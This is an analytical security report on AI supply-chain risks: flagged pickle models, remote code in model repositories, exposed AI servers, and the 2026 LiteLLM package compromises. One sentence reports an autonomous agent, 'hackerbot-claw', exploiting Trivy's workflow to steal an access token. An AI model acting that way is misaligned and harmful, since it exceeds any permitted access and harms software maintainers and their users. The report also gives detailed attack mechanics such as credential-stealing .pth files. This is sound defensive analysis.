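Because a program can name a model without loading it, or load it safely, Nguyen and colleagues looked for calls that could trigger the specific problem for which each model was flagged. They excluded code that only downloads files. In the five frameworks they examined, they found 554 relevant loading calls and judged 553 unsafe. Of the unsafe calls, 272 used functions that the researchers classed as having no safeguard against dangerous pickle files, and 261 omitted or switched off an available safeguard. The other 20 involved Keras or TensorFlow.

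The 553 figure probably overstates the danger, because the study treats a missing safety setting as unsafe even where the default is safe. Keras and recent versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default, and Transformers uses safetensors files by default when they exist. Whether a call is dangerous therefore depends on the installed library version and the files in the model's repository, which can't be determined from the line of code alone.

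A flag is also weak evidence of an attack because scanners raise many false alarms. Most of the 5,040 repositories may refer only to harmless models.

### One sentiment model and its derivatives

The most-referenced flagged model, apart from the test models, is a classifier that the paper calls lxyuan/distilbert-student. It judges whether a text is positive or negative and has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its pickle file could run code during loading. Its name appears 594 times in 449 repositories, five of which publish container images. It also appears in 82 hosted apps, and developers have trained 24 derivatives from it.

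Nguyen and colleagues say at one point that the model was confirmed to be malicious, but the evidence they give is the scanner's flag, and they do not describe any harmful code in the file.

Only four of the 24 derivatives have moved to safetensors, while the others kept the older PyTorch format. An unsafe format can pass from one model to the next more easily than an attack can. When a developer trains a model further and saves it, PyTorch normally writes a new pickle file from the objects in memory. Malicious instructions in the original file would therefore not carry over, though they would already have run on the developer's machine.

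Of the 3,765 flagged models in the database that name a parent model, only 57 have a parent that is also flagged. Some parents may not have been scanned, but in many cases the flagged content probably first appeared in the derivative.

The paper's main example of a flagged model reaching production software is activepieces, an open-source automation tool. Its Hugging Face plugin refers to the sentiment model, and the project publishes container images. But the plugin is written in TypeScript, which cannot load a Python pickle file by itself, so it probably sends text to a copy of the model running elsewhere. If so, a malicious model file would endanger whoever runs that copy, not the companies that install activepieces.

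Given these objections, the study is better evidence about developers' habits than about attacks. Thousands of public projects refer to models that a public database has flagged, and the code that loads them seldom includes a check. If one of these models contained an attack, a warning on its hub page would not stop programs that already refer to it from loading it. The researchers suggest showing such warnings when a program requests the file. Many frameworks fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so changing those functions would affect a lot of software.

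The study cannot show whether companies' private code is better. A company may review its models more carefully than a hobbyist, but its engineers may copy model-loading code from public projects.

### How often models bring their own code

Nguyen and colleagues found 48 places where code loaded a flagged model with `trust_remote_code` turned on. This setting lets Transformers run the publisher's Python files. Somebody had to write it into the code, so these cases are stronger evidence than a missing safeguard. One example used Sentence Transformers, a library for search models like Northmoor's.

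The setting has no effect if the repository contains no code to run. But the publisher could add code later, and a program that leaves the setting on without pinning the revision would then run it.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* identified custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face (1.74%) and in 4.65% of those on ModelScope. The count includes any repository with a file that has a typical name, such as `tokenizer.py`, so some of these models may load without their custom code.

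The number of new repositories with custom code rose from dozens a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025. About 64% of those on Hugging Face are for generating text. Another 13% are for feature extraction, which includes many search models, so Northmoor's engineer could easily come across a repository with custom code.

The researchers also ran Bandit, a tool that looks for risky Python code, on the files that could run during loading. It raised at least one warning for 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Most warnings were trivial, and 78% concerned `assert`, a common statement that stops a program if a condition is false. But 3,803 warnings were about unsafe downloads from Hugging Face, which Bandit reports when code fetches a file without specifying a fixed revision. Northmoor could therefore pin the search model's repository and still run code from it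 that downloads something unpinned.

The researchers read about 600 online discussions of `trust_remote_code` and its PyTorch equivalent, and found persistent confusion among developers about the implications of running remote code. They found these discussions by searching for the names of the settings, so the sample does not measure how common the confusion is among developers in general.

### Models without a fixed version

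As of December 2026, there appears to be no direct count of how often application code pins its Hugging Face models to a fixed version. *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest figure, from a scan of 692 open-source projects that use language models. The scanning tool looks for nine kinds of poor practice, including calls that request a model by a name that can later refer to a different version. It found this problem in 381 projects (55%), more than any other. In a hand-labeled sample, 87% of the tool's version warnings were correct, and it found 86% of the real cases.

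The 55% covers both requesting a model from a hub without giving a revision and asking a paid service for a model by its family name, which lets the provider choose the version. Northmoor's assistant could do the first with its search model and the second with its paid language model. A digest would fix the first problem but not the second, because Northmoor never receives the paid model's files. The tool reads each file separately, so it can wrongly flag a project that sets the version in a central settings file.

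The code for *ASCENT* (2026), a research project on how language models handle long texts, is much stricter. It loads every model from a fixed Hugging Face revision. For many models, it also records the size and digest of each weight file, recomputes the digests before loading, and stops if one does not match. Researchers have a particular reason to do this because they need repeatable results, so this one project is little evidence of normal practice.

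Pinning matters partly because publishers revise their models after release. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (2025) classifies the changes that publishers make on Hugging Face and in the related GitHub repositories. They include new settings, such as a different maximum input length, and added or removed package dependencies. If the publisher of Northmoor's search model lowered the maximum input length, a program that requested the model by name alone could pick up the new setting at its next download and start ignoring the ends of long policy documents.

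Projects that use AI models rarely change which ones they use. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) studied 4,988 releases of 323 GitHub projects. They compared consecutive releases, starting when each project first used a model, and found that the models changed in 406 of 2,814 comparisons (14%). Libraries changed about three times as often.

This comparison is uneven, because a new version of a library counts as a change but a new revision of a model under the same name does not. The projects were also more mature and active than most, since the study required regular releases. Developers mostly added new models without removing the old ones, and sometimes added a model only to test another. This matters for security debt because a project that works this way has more models to track and recheck each year.

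### Old packages around the models

Known vulnerabilities are easier to count in packages than in models because the CVE catalog lists the affected versions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined the GitHub repositories of 52 open language models in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*. Of the 33 that listed their dependencies in a standard file, 25 (76%) allowed at least one package version with a known vulnerability. The Transformers library was the most affected: 18 of 22 cases allowed vulnerable versions.

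The researchers found vulnerable versions in 19.8% of entries that named an exact version and 28.5% of entries that gave a range. This difference does not support their conclusion that ranges carry more risk, because they count a range as vulnerable if it includes any vulnerable version. A fresh installation normally fetches the newest version in the range, which may already contain the fix. The dependency list for StarCoder, a model for writing code, specified exactly version 4.28.1 of Transformers, so everyone who followed the list got a version with known flaws.

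The 76% figure also does not show how many projects an attacker could harm, because a project may never call the vulnerable part of a package. Liu, Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and call their measure potential exposure. The repositories date from 2021 on average, and some may be little more than archived research code. A company that copies a dependency list from one of them would still install the old packages.

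Only nine of the 52 projects had accepted a code change to deal with a vulnerability. When projects updated a package, half of the updates came within 11 days of the fixed version's release. This figure leaves out every project that never updated, so it may make the projects as a whole seem quicker to update than they were.

A dependency list can also become unsafe without anybody editing it. Half of the 890 vulnerabilities in the study had been present for more than 56 months before they became public. TensorFlow, Django and Ansible accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities, so they strongly influence this figure. A package with no known flaws when Northmoor installs it may still contain several unreported ones.

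### What developers discuss

Online discussions can reveal problems that scans of model names and dependency lists would miss. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026; first released in December 2025), an earlier paper by the team that studied flagged models, used keywords and a trained classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions among about 2.2 million from Hugging Face and related GitHub projects. It then analyzed a sample of 753 by hand.

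Dependency problems appeared in 24% of the sampled posts, most often outdated packages with known vulnerabilities. One of these posts concerned the chat-template flaw associated with llama-cpp-python. The researchers also recorded 85 cases of unsafe deserialization, including repeated warnings to a model's publisher about pickle files. Some posts were complaints about scanners that flagged harmless models.

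The total of 312,868 counts posts, not vulnerabilities, and the researchers define security broadly enough to include accidental failures. The most common problem, found in 35% of the sampled posts, was incompatible software that caused crashes or instability. The classifier also wrongly included some posts. About 13% of those drawn for the sample did not concern security. The researchers removed these from the sample, but similar posts remain in the total.

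Only 320 of the discussions were linked to a CVE. Many of the others probably didn't need one, but a company that watches only the CVE catalog would miss early reports of real problems.

The discussions contained far more remedies for software than for models or data:

| Area | Problems recorded | Remedies recorded |
|---|---|---|
| The project's own software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside packages and services | 339 | 289 |
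| Models | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

Developers who found a vulnerable package could usually upgrade, replace or remove it. For problems with a model, they mostly suggested changing the prompt or filtering the output, which leaves the model unchanged.

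## Vulnerability records and internet scans of AI server software

Northmoor's model server and gateway accept requests over a network, so an attacker who can reach them can try to exploit them without tricking an engineer into loading a malicious file. Public vulnerability records list the known flaws in such software, and internet scans count the servers that are reachable from the public internet.

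### How a flaw becomes a public record

A researcher who finds a flaw usually reports it privately to the project's developers, who write a fix, release a new version and publish an advisory naming the affected versions. An organization authorized to assign CVE numbers adds the flaw to the CVE catalog, and services such as the GitHub Advisory Database pass the details to tools that warn companies about vulnerable dependencies. If there is evidence that attackers are using the flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA may add it to a separate list of known exploited vulnerabilities.

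A vulnerability's public record can appear long after its fix. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, had a flaw in its GGUF loader that let a stranger read the server's memory, including keys and other users' conversations. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the fix came out on February 25, 2026, but the flaw became public only on May 5, after delays over its CVE number. For those ten weeks, a company that waited for a CVE entry before updating had no reason to install the fix, though any company that installed every update already had it.

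### What a count of CVEs measures

FoxxeLabs' *2 Million Hosts Exposed* reports that TrendAI Research counted 2,130 CVEs in AI software in 2025, 641 of them rated high or critical. TrendAI expected between 2,800 and 3,600 in 2026. There is more AI software now, and more people are searching it for flaws, so such a rise would not necessarily mean that the software is getting more dangerous. Similarly, a project may have no CVEs because it is well written or because nobody has looked for flaws in it.

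Researchers search for flaws most in popular tools. In about nine months, they disclosed more than 80 in n8n, a workflow automation program that many companies now use to connect AI models to other services, according to *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical* (Hinton, 2026). Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, collected 18 CVEs between 2024 and 2026, according to the internet-scanning company Censys (2026). Four of these are on CISA's list of exploited flaws, which is better evidence of danger than the total of 18, although a flaw gets onto the list only if somebody notices an attack.

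Severity scores are also uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) gives two scores, 6.3 and 9.3, for the same flaw in Meta's Llama software. A company that repairs only critical flaws, usually those rated 9.0 or higher, would repair this one only if it relied on the higher score.

### Recurring faults

Many AI servers have no login by default. Ollama initially accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, which is reasonable on a personal laptop. An engineer can change one setting to let colleagues use it, but if the machine is reachable from the internet, anyone can then run or delete its models, or download new ones to it. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same lack of protection for critical operations across many public AI servers.

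The CVE catalog lists Ollama's missing login as CVE-2025-63389, but LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) says the developers don't plan to add a login, so a company has to put its own in front of the server. The security company Sysdig describes an attacker who found an open Ollama server and used its model to run a hacking tool. The attacker did not need a software flaw, so a scanner that checks only for outdated versions would not have warned the owner.

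Some servers run code that users supply. LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, lets users write their own guardrails, which check a model's inputs and outputs. *Off Guard*, a report from the security company Wiz (Shriki, 2026), explains that an attacker with a valid login could use this feature to run code as root, the account with full control of a system (CVE-2026-59821). Langflow has had several flaws that let an attacker run code without logging in.

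Requiring a login does little good if the server checks keys badly. Shriki's team found that a part of LiteLLM that connects models to outside tools accepted any made-up key (CVE-2026-59822), and confirmed the problem on hundreds of public servers. Of the roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers in their scan, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. On a server with a default master key, anyone who knows that key can exploit the guardrail flaw.

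### ShadowMQ: one mistake in several projects

Large models often run on several machines that exchange messages. Many AI servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a communication library whose Python version includes a convenience function that loads each incoming message as pickle data. If the connection doesn't require a login, anyone who can reach it can send a message that runs code on the receiving machine. Storing the model in safetensors format would not prevent this, because the pickle data arrives in a message, not in the model's files.

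Oligo Security noticed this in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then looked for the same pattern elsewhere and named it ShadowMQ. By late 2025 the projects had responded in different ways:

| Project | CVE | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer, safe engine the default |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a cryptographic check on messages |
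| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another data format |
| SGLang | None | Incomplete fix |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | No fix |

Developers had copied some of this code from one project to another. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Max Server's developers borrowed from both projects. Oligo Security gives no comparable evidence of copying for Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have made the same mistake independently.

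The usual defenses can miss vulnerabilities in copied code. SGLang's developers copied a file from vLLM, but that does not make vLLM a dependency, so a bill of materials would not connect the two, and a warning about vLLM's CVE would not reach a company that runs only SGLang. CVE counts can also be uneven, since this one mistake produced four entries in some projects and none in others that also had it.

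Oligo Security also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Some clearly belonged to working AI servers, but many other kinds of programs use ZeroMQ, so the total is a poor estimate of how many AI servers had the flaw.

### Why attackers want a gateway

A company that uses several AI providers has an account and a secret key for each. A gateway such as LiteLLM stores these keys in one database and issues its own keys to the company's programs, so the company can set budgets and see who is using what. Anyone who can read the database may get every provider key at once. Clark (2026) notes in the Sysdig report *CVE-2026-42208* that such keys often carry administrator rights or allow tens of thousands of dollars of spending a month. Stolen LiteLLM keys also work from any internet address by default.

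Removing the gateway would not necessarily make Northmoor safer. Each program would need its own copy of the provider keys, so staff would have more places to protect and more keys to replace after a breach. The gateway makes this work easier by keeping the keys in one place, but a single flaw in it can expose them all. The malicious LiteLLM releases of early 2026 were so dangerous for the same reason. Servers running n8n have a similar weakness, because they store passwords and keys for the databases, file stores and chat services they connect.

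### Thirty-six hours in April

CVE-2026-42208 was a SQL injection flaw in the step where LiteLLM checks a caller's key. LiteLLM put the key directly into the text of a database query, so an attacker could send a fake key containing database commands. The attack worked without a login because the query was part of the key check. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. Version 1.83.7 passes the key to the database separately from the query text, so the database doesn't treat it as a command.

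Clark gives the times in UTC:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, April 20, 21:14 | LiteLLM's developers publish an advisory on their own project page |
| Friday, April 24, 16:17 | The advisory enters the GitHub Advisory Database, which feeds automated warning tools |
| Sunday, April 26, 04:24 | Sysdig records the first attempt to use the flaw |

The attempt came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory reached the global database. Most of that time fell on a weekend, so a company like Northmoor could have received the warning on Friday afternoon and planned to deal with it on Monday.

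The attacker seems to have prepared for LiteLLM specifically. Common SQL injection tools try many generic commands, but this attacker went straight to the three tables that hold gateway keys, provider keys and configuration secrets. When one spelling of a table name failed, the attacker tried the exact form that LiteLLM uses. LiteLLM's database layout is public, like the rest of its source code, and Clark infers that the attacker had read it or had help from a language model.

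SecurityWeek's *Fresh LiteLLM Vulnerability Exploited Shortly After Disclosure* says that the attack was used to access database tables, but Sysdig saw no use of stolen keys and did not confirm that anyone's server had been compromised. Clark still advises companies to replace all the keys held by any vulnerable gateway that was reachable from the internet.

The 36-hour figure depends on which disclosure it is counted from. Anyone watching LiteLLM's own page could have read about the flaw on Monday, more than five days before the attempt. Sysdig also sees only part of the internet, so someone may have tried the flaw earlier elsewhere. CISA listed the flaw as exploited only after Clark's report appeared on April 27, so a company that waited for that listing would have acted after the first known attempt.

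### Counting servers on the public internet

To count exposed servers, a scanner contacts a huge number of internet addresses and looks for replies typical of a certain program. It may then request the version number or a list of models. The count depends on which ports (numbered connection points on a machine) are scanned. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports that more than a quarter of the Ollama servers it found were not using the program's standard port, so a scan of that port alone would miss them.

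The latest broad count, also from Censys, found 267,915 addresses with AI-related software in July 2026, up 63% from 164,088 in October 2025. It covers 44 products, and n8n alone accounts for 113,926 of the addresses (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). The total therefore depends heavily on whether n8n, which began as a general automation tool, counts as AI software. An earlier Censys preview gave a higher total of about 294,000 addresses for 43 products. An academic scan, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025), had already found 320,102 services across 15 frameworks, so the different totals cannot be read as a trend.

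Hinton reports that 76% of the n8n servers with a readable version ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The scan only read version numbers and did not test whether an attack would work, so an exposed server may still be well protected.

Counts of Ollama servers alone vary even more. The smallest recent count comes from a Rapid7 scan described in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026). The largest in the table below comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

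| Source | Period | What the total covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | September 2025 | Public Ollama servers | 10,600 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Ollama servers without a login | 12,269 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Results of a Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | November 10, 2026 | Open Ollama servers | 7,675 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Addresses seen at least once | 175,108 |

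SentinelLABS counted every address it saw over almost ten months, while the other totals are closer to snapshots. It saw 36% of its addresses only once, while about 23,000 kept appearing. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may also count some machines several times.

Better scanning can be mistaken for growth in the number of servers. The same Shodan search returned 1,139 servers in September 2025 and over 25,000 in April 2026, a 22-fold rise. But Censys found about 10,600 in September 2025, so Shodan was probably missing most of them at the time. Measured from the Censys figure, the increase would be less than threefold.

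### Hobbyists, decoys and real intruders

Many of these servers probably belong to individuals. SentinelLABS found 56% of the Ollama addresses in its data on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. A second grouping of the same data put 32% on telecom and home networks and 32% with the largest cloud companies. Neither grouping identifies the owners, since small businesses may use ordinary broadband and hobbyists may rent cloud servers.

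Some of the servers found by internet scans are decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 that imitate LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama. Good decoys look like real servers to a scanner, so nobody knows how many are in the counts. In the 2025 Censys scan, only about 1,500 of the 10,600 Ollama servers answered a test question. The rest may have been decoys or may have had no working model.

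The scans also miss servers inside company networks. If Northmoor keeps its model server internal, as it should, these totals will not include it. An attacker who got into the network another way could still exploit a flaw in the server.

Attackers look for exposed AI servers. Lenhard's decoys received their first malicious request within five hours and 426,832 requests in four weeks, but requests for a model to generate something came from only about 6% of the addresses. For *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four imitation Ollama servers for 84 days and recorded 290,887 requests. About 79% were only for basic information, such as which models were available, and legitimate research scanners also make such requests. More than a fifth of all requests came from a single address.

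A smaller number were clearly hostile. Some tried to read stored passwords and cloud keys or to install software that mines cryptocurrency. Others tried to rewrite a model's instructions so that it would ask users for a Bitcoin payment. The decoys had no real model or secrets, so the study records what attackers tried but not how often such attacks succeed.

Rapid7's scan found signs of outside access on 4,209 of the 7,675 open Ollama servers (54.8%), mostly in their lists of models. On 1,817 of them, someone had loaded a model from an IP address instead of a named site. These signs suggest that outsiders had changed what was on the servers, but not that they had stolen anything.

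Attackers showed little interest in search models like Northmoor's. Only 228 requests to the imitation servers were for the lists of numbers that such models produce, and all of them looked like simple tests. But on an open Ollama server, an intruder could download a different model and run it at the owner's expense.

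## Case reports of compromised AI packages and a breached model hub

When attackers publish a malicious version of a trusted package, investigators reconstruct the attack from logs, stolen files and the malicious code. Their reports can show how one mistake led to another, which a count of CVEs or flagged models cannot. The reports are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, because unnoticed attacks go unreported. Investigators also tend to work for the breached company or a security vendor, and both have an interest in how the attack is described.

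Attackers got malicious releases of LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, onto PyPI twice in 2026, in March and October. They used a different route each time, and LiteLLM's developers published an account of each attack.

### March: a hijacked security scanner

The March compromise began with Trivy, an open-source tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build pipelines. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, traces the compromise to late February, when an autonomous software agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and took a privileged access token. Aqua Security replaced its credentials on March 1, but not all at the same moment, so an intruder may have been able to read some of the new ones. About three weeks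 later, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access.

On March 19, TeamPCP published a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The group also tampered with Trivy's GitHub action, a ready-made step that developers add to their pipelines, by moving 76 of the action's 77 version labels to malicious code. Pipelines that used one of those labels got the attackers' code under the same version number as before.

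LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their own pipeline. Their script always installed the latest version of Trivy, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists two further weaknesses: all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, and the passwords for publishing releases were permanently stored there. The malicious version of Trivy could read those passwords, although Trivy didn't need them.

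LiteLLM 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on March 24, with added code that stole passwords and keys. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), PyPI quarantined both releases after about 40 minutes, which blocked further downloads. The security company Snyk, in *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, puts the quarantine at about 13:38, which would make the exposure three hours. LiteLLM advised companies to check every installation made before 16:00, a cutoff later than either estimate.

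The code searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and keys for AI services. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. If that failed, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and uploaded the stolen data to it, so some companies may have published their secrets without knowing it.

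Accounts differ on how the two releases reached PyPI. SOCRadar writes at one point that the infected build published them. LiteLLM says attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the files directly, perhaps through a maintainer's account. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the releases to an API token exposed through Trivy. These accounts are mostly consistent if Trivy stole the token during a scan and the attackers used it later from their own machines. That would also explain why LiteLLM's public source code stayed clean. Reviewing that code on GitHub would not have revealed the compromise.

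Public vulnerability records were updated too late to help. CISA added the Trivy compromise to its list of exploited flaws on March 26, a week after the malicious Trivy release and two days after the malicious LiteLLM releases.

### Why the code ran without an import

Version 1.82.7 of the Python package LiteLLM contained malicious code in the file that runs its gateway server, so the code ran only when a program imported that file. Version 1.82.8 contained the same code but added a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which let the code run without that import (HiddenLayer, *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*, 2026).

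Whenever Python starts, it reads any files ending in .pth in the folder where it keeps installed packages. (PyTorch model files can have the same ending but are unrelated.) Developers mostly use these files to list the locations of other packages, but Python also executes any line that begins with "import". The malware therefore ran each time anybody started a Python program in that environment, even one that had nothing to do with AI.

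The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. The malware launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched a third, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. According to Snyk, a developer named McMahon investigated his frozen computer, found the file and published his findings. Without this bug, the malware could have stayed on PyPI for much longer. Other attackers may not have made such a mistake, which is one reason known cases are a poor basis for estimating how often packages are compromised.

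The October malware used startup files too. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes a 12-byte file, `cook.pth`, containing only the instruction "import cook", which loaded the credential stealer. A second file was named `sitecustomize.py`, a name Python looks for at startup so that administrators can adjust their installation. It started a background process that ran the stealer again every hour, then downloaded and ran any new code the attackers supplied.

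Several popular AI frameworks, including MLflow and CrewAI, could install LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. If Northmoor's document-search framework had done so for a feature that the insurer never used, an engineer who searched Northmoor's code for "litellm" would find no mention of it and might conclude that the company was safe. Northmoor would need to determine whether the package was ever installed on a machine, including temporary build machines that no longer exist. Without a bill of materials or saved build logs, it might be unable to do so.

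### October: malware from the official pipeline

The October compromise began with a mistake in May. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe it in LiteLLM's own root-cause analysis, and The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives more exact times:

| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 27 | LiteLLM's developers accidentally publish a master key on GitHub; they remove the file but do not revoke the key |
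| October 10 | An attacker uses the key and takes GitHub tokens from the organization's owner and two engineers |
| October 21, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker changes the release pipeline so that it builds from a lookalike repository |
| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | The pipeline publishes matching Docker images |
| 12:06 | A researcher at the security company Upwind reports the attack |
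| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the release |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes cleaning up the labels on its Docker images |

The key gave access to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. The system submitted these changes using a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The token's permissions were not limited to this task, though they could have been. GitHub also treated anyone using the token as having already passed the second login check.

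The attacker used the owner's token to run jobs in LiteLLM's internal repositories. These jobs collected other secrets, including the two engineers' tokens, and the attacker deleted the job records minutes later. The attacker also got into several other internal systems and searched them mainly for keys to paid AI services. LiteLLM's staff seem to have noticed nothing in the eleven days between the first intrusion and the malicious release.

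LiteLLM's strict approval rules initially blocked the attacker's attempt to change the release repository through an ordinary proposal. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the rules off. After that, the pipeline fetched its source code from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm", a difference of one hyphen.

Publishing a release also normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The developers had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the original rule anyway. Doing so would have left more traces, which might have alerted someone sooner.

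The source code in LiteLLM's repository was clean, as in March. Singh compared it with the published package and found one added line in a settings file, which made the build tool include the attacker's folder. The release also did not match its GitHub tag, where the source code listed its version as 1.108.0. An automatic comparison could have caught this, but only if someone had run it before installing the package.

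PyPI quarantined the release 1 hour and 44 minutes after publication. Jensen and Wang write that the company learned of the release shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California), nearly an hour after Upwind's report. Removing the Docker images took longer because staff had to wake the people with access to the registry that distributes the images.

### Why the March reforms did not prevent October

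LiteLLM's developers made substantial security changes after March, but LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that these did not prevent the October attack. The root-cause analysis helps explain why. Most of the changes protected the pipeline from a bad component inside it, but the October attacker had the powers of the pipeline's owner.

| Reform begun after March | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing | The attacker used the publishing step itself |
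| Short-lived publishing credentials in place of stored passwords | The attacker did not need a publishing password, because the official pipeline had permission to publish |
| Pinned tools and a waiting period before updates | No outside tool was involved; the attacker changed where the pipeline got its source code |
| Signed releases, so that users could confirm their origin | The pipeline signed the malicious release |

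The reforms would probably have stopped a repeat of the March attack, but they did not cover an experimental system outside the release process that held the organization's most powerful token. LiteLLM has since replaced its key for signing Docker images and moved to a method that needs no stored key, although a hijacked pipeline could still produce a valid signature.

Both compromises also began with a credential that someone already knew had leaked. Aqua Security did not fully replace its credentials, and LiteLLM's developers listed the master key for revocation but left it active for 136 days before the attacker used it. The key was security debt in the strict sense, but it had no CVE entry and was not a dependency, so neither Veracode's counts nor a scan of LiteLLM's packages would have included it. LiteLLM's users had no way to see or fix this debt because it was in another company.

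### Versions, labels and digests

The two attacks also test different ways of pinning. The following table shows what Northmoor would have received if it had downloaded LiteLLM while the malicious releases were available:

| What Northmoor requested | March 24 | October 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The newest version on PyPI | Malware | Malware |
| An exact earlier version on PyPI | Clean | Clean |
| The official Docker image labeled `latest` | Clean | Malware |
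| The official Docker image of an exact earlier version | Clean | Clean |
| The official Docker image with an earlier digest | Clean | Clean |

The March compromise did not affect users of the official Docker image. LiteLLM credits the image's pinned dependencies, which kept the malicious PyPI packages out of the build. The attackers may also have chosen not to replace the image. Dholakia and Jaff list the passwords for publishing Docker images among the secrets in the shared environment, so the attackers might have been able to do so.

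Using the Docker image would not by itself have protected Northmoor in October, though it could reasonably have concluded from March that the image was the safer choice. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, the labels `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images until 14:20 on both Docker Hub, the largest public registry, and GitHub's registry. A server set to fetch `main-stable` at each restart would have received the malware if it restarted during those two and a half hours, even though nobody at Northmoor had changed anything. The word "stable" described the publisher's intention and gave no technical protection.

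Pinning an exact version number was enough to protect projects in both LiteLLM attacks, but not in the Trivy attack. PyPI doesn't allow anybody to replace a published file with a different one of the same name. On GitHub and many Docker registries, however, a version number is a label that whoever controls the project may be able to move to different code. When TeamPCP moved 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub action, projects that had pinned one of those labels got the malicious code. Projects that had pinned the action to the commit hash of an earlier version would have kept the clean code.

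A digest is the most reliable of the three, but it locks in whatever file the company chose, whether or not that file is safe. If an engineer at Northmoor had recorded the digest of version 1.107.0 at noon on October 21, the company would have kept reinstalling the same malware from any source that still had a copy.

Pinning also has to cover all of a package's dependencies. A company that pinned its AI framework but let the installer choose versions of the framework's dependencies could still have installed the March malware. LiteLLM specifically warned users about this route.

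Staying on an old version is also risky. After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a later release. A company still on 1.82.6 in late April was safe from the malware but exposed to CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw that attackers tried to exploit within days of its disclosure.

### Estimates of the damage

Most of the large figures for the March attack come from one collection of stolen files. In August, the threat-intelligence company CloudSEK reported that it had obtained about 434,000 files captured by the attackers and linked them to more than 2,500 organizations. Headlines tied these numbers to LiteLLM, including *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026). An article by the security vendor Corgea (2026) describes the files as 434,000 build pipelines, although one pipeline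 can produce many files. It also cites a narrower analysis by the company StepSecurity, which counted 78,330 secrets across 2,186 organizations.

CloudSEK warned that its figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every organization listed, according to CPO Magazine. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) also states that the totals are "not a victim count".

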